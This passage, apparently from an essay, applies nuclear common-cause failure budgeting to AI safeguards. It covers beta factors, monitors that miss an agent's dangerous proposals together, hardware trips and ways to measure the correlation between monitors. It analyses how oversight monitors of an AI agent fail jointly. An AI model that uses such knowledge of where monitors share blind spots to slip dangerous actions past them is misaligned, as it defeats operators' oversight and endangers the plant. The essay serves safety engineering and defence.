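The shared line is the product of β and p, so halving either one has the same calculated effect. But p can fall by half at a constant β only if the shared misses also fall by half. A developer who works on each safeguard alone may mostly remove the separate misses, as in the fourth row. Each safeguard's test result then improves from 1% to 0.75%, but the risk doesn't change. In the last row, the test results improve by the same amount and the risk halves, a difference that only a joint test could reveal.

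For these safeguards, the budget's line for shared causes is larger than the product of the three miss rates unless β is below about p², or 1 in 10,000. Halving p would be far more valuable if β were almost zero, because it would cut that product eightfold.

The owners have to change the plant to meet the budget. In its principles, ONR prefers a design that avoids a hazard to one that controls it. Suppose 95% of the agent's dangerous proposals involve valves it doesn't need to operate. Removing its access to them would reduce dangerous actions from one a year to one in 20 years. This divides every line of the budget by 20, whatever the value of β.

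The owners also install a pressure trip, a simple hardware device that shuts the process down when its own sensor detects too much pressure. They assume it fails on 1 demand in 1,000, a rate that about 3,000 tests without a failure could support. The AI safeguards now fail on about 6 dangerous actions in 1,000, including those the log omits.

Finally, the owners reserve half of the budget for causes that defeat both the AI safeguards and the trip, such as one contractor's mistake in maintaining both. They borrow ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 for the probability of such a cause.

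| Line | Calculation | Disasters per million years |
|---|---|---|
| AI safeguards and trip fail separately | 0.05 × 0.006 × 0.001 | 0.3 |
| One cause defeats both | 0.05 × 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| Left for other errors | | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.0 |

The result no longer depends much on β. Even if every miss by an AI safeguard were shared, the first line would rise only to 0.55, and the total, excluding the allowance for other errors, would rise only to 1.05.

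The budget now depends on the reserved line instead. ONR's figure is for simple systems, and its range for complex or novel ones begins at 1 in 10,000, which would raise that line to 5 per million years. But applying the limit to the AI safeguards and the trip combined is stricter than the approach taken for Sizewell B, where the justification multiplied the claims for the two systems to reach 1 in 10 million. The trip must also be able to stop nearly every dangerous action. If 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions caused a disaster without raising the pressure, those actions alone would add 0.3 and put the total over budget.

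### Objections to a separate line

No failure record supports a beta factor for AI, so a figure of 0.5 is a guess, even if it looks like an engineering estimate. But multiplying the miss rates in the original budget amounted to setting β to zero, which no record supports either. Nuclear engineers have a milder form of the same problem. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, report that the risk from digital controls remains hard to quantify because operating experience is limited and analysts do not classify failures consistently. Regulators have nevertheless licensed such systems, by limiting the claim or by assuming that the failure happens.

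Developers can also start collecting the missing data. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses flaws from the system it checks and from an unrelated source. If the plant's monitor missed 4% of the agent's own dangerous proposals and 1% of those written by engineers, the ratio would be 4, and the owners should not use 1% in their budget. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest planting known faults in AI agents and having auditors of every grade look for them, in groups of three or more. Such tests would measure β at ordinary failure rates, but anyone budgeting for catastrophes would still have to extend the result to rarer events.

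A second difficulty is that the more diverse safeguard may be the weaker one. Suppose the plant has a monitor that misses 1% of dangerous actions and can add one of two others. The first also misses 1%, but it is closely related to the existing monitor, with a β of 0.5. The second is cruder and misses 10%, independently of the existing monitor. Adding the related monitor would leave about 5 dangerous actions in 1,000 missed by both monitors, while adding the crude one would leave only 1 in 1,000. This is because the related monitor misses about half of the actions that the existing monitor misses, and the crude one misses only a tenth of them. The better addition is whichever monitor misses the smaller share of those actions, even if it misses more dangerous actions overall.

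US policy accepts this trade. The diverse backup for a digital reactor system does not have to be classed as safety equipment, as long as it is good enough to work reliably when needed. This does not justify replacing a strong safeguard with a weak one, and a crude tool may also raise many more false alarms. Littlewood and Miller's work on forced diversity showed that using a different method helps only if different inputs are difficult for it.

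A limit on credit could also discourage useful layers. If a fourth safeguard does not change the figure an operator may claim, the operator has less reason to pay for it, even if it would sometimes prevent an accident. Little is lost if that safeguard is of the same kind as the others, because it could reduce only the 0.1 in the first version of the plant's budget and would leave the other 6,000 almost unchanged. Such a layer can even do harm. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis of a second check that misses everything the first one misses. If the second check also blocks some harmless actions, dangerous ones make up a larger share of those that get through. ONR also warns that adding identical relief valves increases the risk that one opens when it should not.

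The objection is stronger for a layer that is truly different, because a fixed limit may give it no credit either. ONR allows a better figure when an operator has good data, and the 2023 change to US policy lets applicants use risk estimates to justify their choice of defences. An AI budget could likewise give a new layer credit, but only for the coupling factor it removes. For example, a second log from a separate source would reduce the plant's log line from 1,000 towards zero, and the owners could check this by counting how often both logs omit the same step.
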